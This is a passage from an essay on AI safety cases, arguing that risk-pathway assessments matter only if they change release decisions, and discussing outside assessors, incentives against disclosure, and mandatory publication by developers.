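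Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising bad ones. They are probably right about how the method should work, but that doesn't show that AI companies would use it well, just as having a good checklist didn't ensure that Ontario's hospitals used it well. A better test is whether the assessment ever changes a decision. However thorough the work looks, it is probably just paperwork if a company has assessed ten models and analysing pathways has never delayed a release or led to a new safeguard.

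The blocking rule could make this worse by giving developers a reason not to find pathways, since a team that searches hard may block its own release while a careless team passes because it found none. This is another reason for outsiders to draw their own pathways first, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. Embedded assessors would be well placed to do this because they could also see which tests run without monitoring.

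Outsiders can only do this if companies give them access or publish their arguments, and criticism may discourage both. Google DeepMind published an unusually clear safety case and received a long list of its faults, while companies that published nothing avoided such a review. Barrett and colleagues worried about this and tried to keep their criticism constructive. METR acknowledges that the same concern influenced some of how it drafted and edited its report on OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions. A law requiring every large developer to publish its pathways would remove much of the disadvantage of publishing first.
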